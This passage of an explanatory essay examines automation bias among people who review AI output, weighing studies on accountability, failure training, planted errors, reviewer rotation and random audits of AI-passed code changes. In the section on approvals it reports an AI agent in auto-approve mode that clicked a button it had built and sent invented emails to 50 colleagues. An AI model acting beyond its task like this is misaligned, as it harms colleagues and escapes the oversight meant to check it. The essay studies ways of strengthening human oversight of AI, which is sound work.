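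When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried this with professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots may already feel accountable for every flight, so an experimenter's instruction would add little. Those who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel that way. An engineer whose name is already on every approval may be more like the pilots than the students.

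Accountability gets harder to maintain as AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. Suppose a proper check takes a reviewer $5 worth of effort and finds every fault. If one change in 20 is faulty, a bonus of $100 per fault found makes checking worth the effort. If only one in 200 is faulty, the bonus has to be $1,000.

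Many employers reward speed rather than careful checking. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey of 230 US bank professionals, in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety measures and 27% chose misaligned incentives. The two risks are connected because people whose bonuses depend on how many cases they clear have a reason to agree with the AI.

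### Short returns to manual work

Taking over an automated task for a while makes people start checking it again. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had volunteers watch an automated engine monitor for three half-hour sessions while also steering and managing fuel. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes. Another group did so only if they had been monitoring the automation poorly, and control groups never took over.

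All the groups caught few automation failures in their first 40 minutes with the automated system. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that could take over caught significantly more. The version for people who monitor poorly is attractive because it takes time only from those who seem to need it.

Ten minutes out of 90 is a small share of the time, but the test ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show whether the benefit would last a day. A software team could try this by withholding the AI's findings on a few changes each morning. Such short spells might have to be frequent, because they would be meant to restore attention rather than to preserve skill, which is the purpose of the minimum-practice rules for pilots and reactor operators.

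### Training that includes failures

Most workers hear that an AI can make mistakes. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether people check an aid better if they also experience its mistakes. Engineering students learned to run a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All of them were told that the aid could fail. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew about the misses.

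In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups' miss rates were similar, at 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one real failure what the others had learned in training, where a mistake does no harm.

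The lesson didn't carry over to a different kind of failure. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students acted on it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of the students who acted on it had looked up all the information that showed it was wrong. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues describe, students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. A company would therefore have to show reviewers both faults the AI missed and false claims it made. The later experiment had usable data from only 23 participants, and the training and the test took place on the same day.

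Skitka tried easier methods in the follow-up experiment with 144 students. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions had no effect, and neither did telling students they must check every instruction. Students who learned about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. These results suggest that a standing notice saying "AI can make mistakes" will do very little.

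*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. That is right if "prevent" means eliminate, since Skitka's best-trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. But a short explanation that reduces such errors by a third is still useful. In Dissanayake and colleagues' more recent experiment with a coding agent, participants also caught more silent defects after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed, though practice may have contributed.

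### Planted errors with feedback

People are more likely to miss something they rarely see. In one artificial baggage-screening task, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not consistently change. This shift in how much evidence people needed may be somewhat smaller than the average suggests, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

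Planted errors make targets seem more common. Airports typically add images of fake weapons and bombs to X-rays of real bags and immediately tell screeners whether they caught them. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people from missing rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding a second searcher. Only one worked, which was giving people short periods of frequent targets with feedback.

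*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 extra bags. Half the bags in each burst contained a target, and participants learned whether they were right. The rarity of targets in the other bags no longer raised the miss rate, but false alarms increased. The bursts also added 400 bags to a workload of 1,000, and their effect wears off after a few dozen cases.

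Chen and Howe then tested whether planted targets could replace a second reader in breast screening. Students searched for tumour-like blobs, either in pairs or alone, with the same workload. For those working alone, extra blobs were planted so that 44% of all images contained one. They probably found more of the real targets than the pairs did, but their false alarms almost tripled, to around 20%, and they were no better at telling tumours from harmless spots. The researchers advised against a clinical trial. In studies of newly trained airport screeners and of laboratory staff who examine cervical cells, however, bursts of planted targets did improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless items.

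Planted errors are therefore most useful where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. A reviewer who questions ten sound changes to a login system to catch one fault has probably used the time well. The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. In another of Wolfe's experiments, frequently seeing water bottles did not help people find rare guns, but frequently seeing one kind of tool helped them find rarer tools. Planting misspelled variable names would probably not help a reviewer notice a missing security check.

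Feedback can also make checking worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more reluctant to report rare targets when they got feedback on every case, most of it confirming that nothing was there. Giving feedback during bursts of planted errors avoids this.

American Banker reports that Leigh Coney, a consultant, advises banks to occasionally insert errors into AI output, record who catches them and share the anonymised results with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, to find those who are often confident but wrong. Both proposals are untested. A few planted errors a month could show a bank roughly what share its staff catch, but they probably wouldn't keep staff alert, because the experiments that restored attention used hundreds.

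### Fewer requests, rotation and audits of approvals

Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, describes "approval fatigue" on her team at Google, where developers got so many small requests from AI agents that they began to click "Approve" by reflex. The team now blocks requests in the evenings and at weekends. An AI also writes a guide to each pull request, explaining what it changes, what it might break and how risky it is. Boonstra reports no measurements of either change. Blocking requests at certain hours postpones them without reducing their number, and a guide could narrow a reviewer's search, as ChatGPT's comments did in Tufano and colleagues' experiment.

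Removing all approvals is dangerous. While running an agent in a mode that automatically approved every action, Boonstra asked it to create a button. The agent clicked the new button, connected to an old email program and sent invented messages to 50 colleagues. Teams that want fewer approval requests have to choose which ones to drop, for example by routing changes according to risk, as Meta does.

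Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that none handles too many of the agents' pull requests. Their finding that approvals rose with experience gives this some support, but they did not test rotation itself. Even in airport security, where rotation is standard, there is little evidence for it. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes over time. In software, rotation also has a drawback, because reviewers who are new to a part of the code know less about what it should do. Rotation won't help if everyone on the rota has already formed the same habit.

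Yu and colleagues also suggest that someone recheck the work after a reviewer approves many changes in a row. Such a run doesn't prove the reviewer was careless, because its likelihood depends on how good the work is. If 95% of changes are sound, a perfect reviewer has a 36% chance of approving any given 20 in a row. But in Yu and colleagues' data, even the most experienced reviewers approved only 42% of changes, and at that rate the chance of approving ten in a row is about 1 in 5,000.

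Coney also suggests a weekly "AI skeptic", who looks for errors that colleagues missed, and occasional reviews by outside experts. The skeptic is expected to object, which may help junior staff who would otherwise hesitate.

### A random audit of what the AI passed

Audits of long runs look only at suspicious patterns, whereas a random sample can show how many faults get through overall. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track defects in randomly selected AI output and record what human review each item had, how much AI helped with that review, and when someone found the defect.

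Suppose an AI reviewer passes 1,000 changes a week, and 2% of them contain a fault it missed. Engineers recheck 50 at random. On average they examine one faulty change a week, and the chance of examining at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A week in which they find no faults is therefore only weak evidence that the AI misses few. Even if the engineers catch every fault in the changes they recheck, finding none is consistent with a true rate of almost 6%.

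After 13 weeks, the engineers could estimate the fault rate more precisely. They would have rechecked 650 changes and would expect to have found 13 faults, which would put the true rate between about 1.1% and 3.4%. If the rate then doubled, they would expect to find about 26 faults in the next quarter. The engineers could also learn from the faults which kinds of error the AI tends to miss.

Severe faults are much harder to measure this way. Suppose one change in 10,000 contains a fault that could bring down the whole service.

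| Length of audit | Changes rechecked | Ordinary faults expected in the sample | Severe faults passed by the AI, on average | Chance that the sample includes a severe fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 50 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5% |
| 13 weeks | 650 | 13 | 1.3 | 6% |
| 1 year | 2,600 | 52 | 5.2 | 23% |

The company would probably learn about severe faults from outages before the audit found one. Even if the audit found no severe faults in a full year, there could still be as many as 60 a year.

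Sampling risky changes more heavily helps. If half of the severe faults are in the 50 changes a week that affect payments or logins, the engineers could recheck 25 of those and 25 of the other 950. They would then examine about 26% of the severe faults instead of 5%, for the same effort. To estimate the overall fault rate, they would have to weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. They would still miss severe faults in places that nobody considered risky.

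The auditors can miss faults too. If they catch only 60%, a true rate of 2% will look like 1.2%, and the chance that they find a fault in any week drops to 45%. They also know that the AI passed everything in the sample, which may make them less careful. Mixing in a few changes with planted faults would give them a reason to keep looking and show how many faults they miss.

### Does this bring back the work that people had no time for?

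*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that an organisation can't have both the full savings from automating its analysis and real human oversight of the results, because that oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that AI was supposed to free up. American Banker quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University describing a hypothetical agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes, which a person then spends 11 hours verifying.

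*Flow-by-Flow* adds that better AI doesn't necessarily remove the problem. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half. Having another AI verify the results only postpones the problem, because the person who answers for them still has to check that AI's work.

The objection is convincing against requiring people to check everything. Reviewing 1,000 changes a week at 20 minutes each takes 333 hours, or about nine engineers' full working time. If a company requires this without hiring enough engineers, its staff will sign off on changes without really checking them, much as staff at the Australian children's hospital did with double-checks.

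Rechecking 50 changes takes about 17 hours, less than half of one engineer's week. Supporters of this approach can argue that a small amount of protected time does more good than a large duty that engineers mostly neglect, but it catches more faults directly only if they have almost stopped doing the large duty. The audit examines 5% of the changes, so it catches at most about 5% of the faults. If engineers instead spent those 17 hours glancing at every change for a minute and noticed one fault in ten, they would catch twice as many.

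The stronger reason for the audit is that it shows the company what to fix. If about five of the 20 faults that get through each week are of one kind, the engineers will probably find several of that kind within three months. An automated test could stop those five or so faults every week without further human effort. Glances might catch more faults at first, but they wouldn't show how many remain. No trial has compared the two, and the audit's advantage depends on whether the company acts on what it finds.

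The time also has to be protected in practice. If engineers do the rechecks only when their queues are short, they will skip them in the busiest weeks. Hurried work in those weeks may well contain the most faults, and the audit will make the AI look better than it is.
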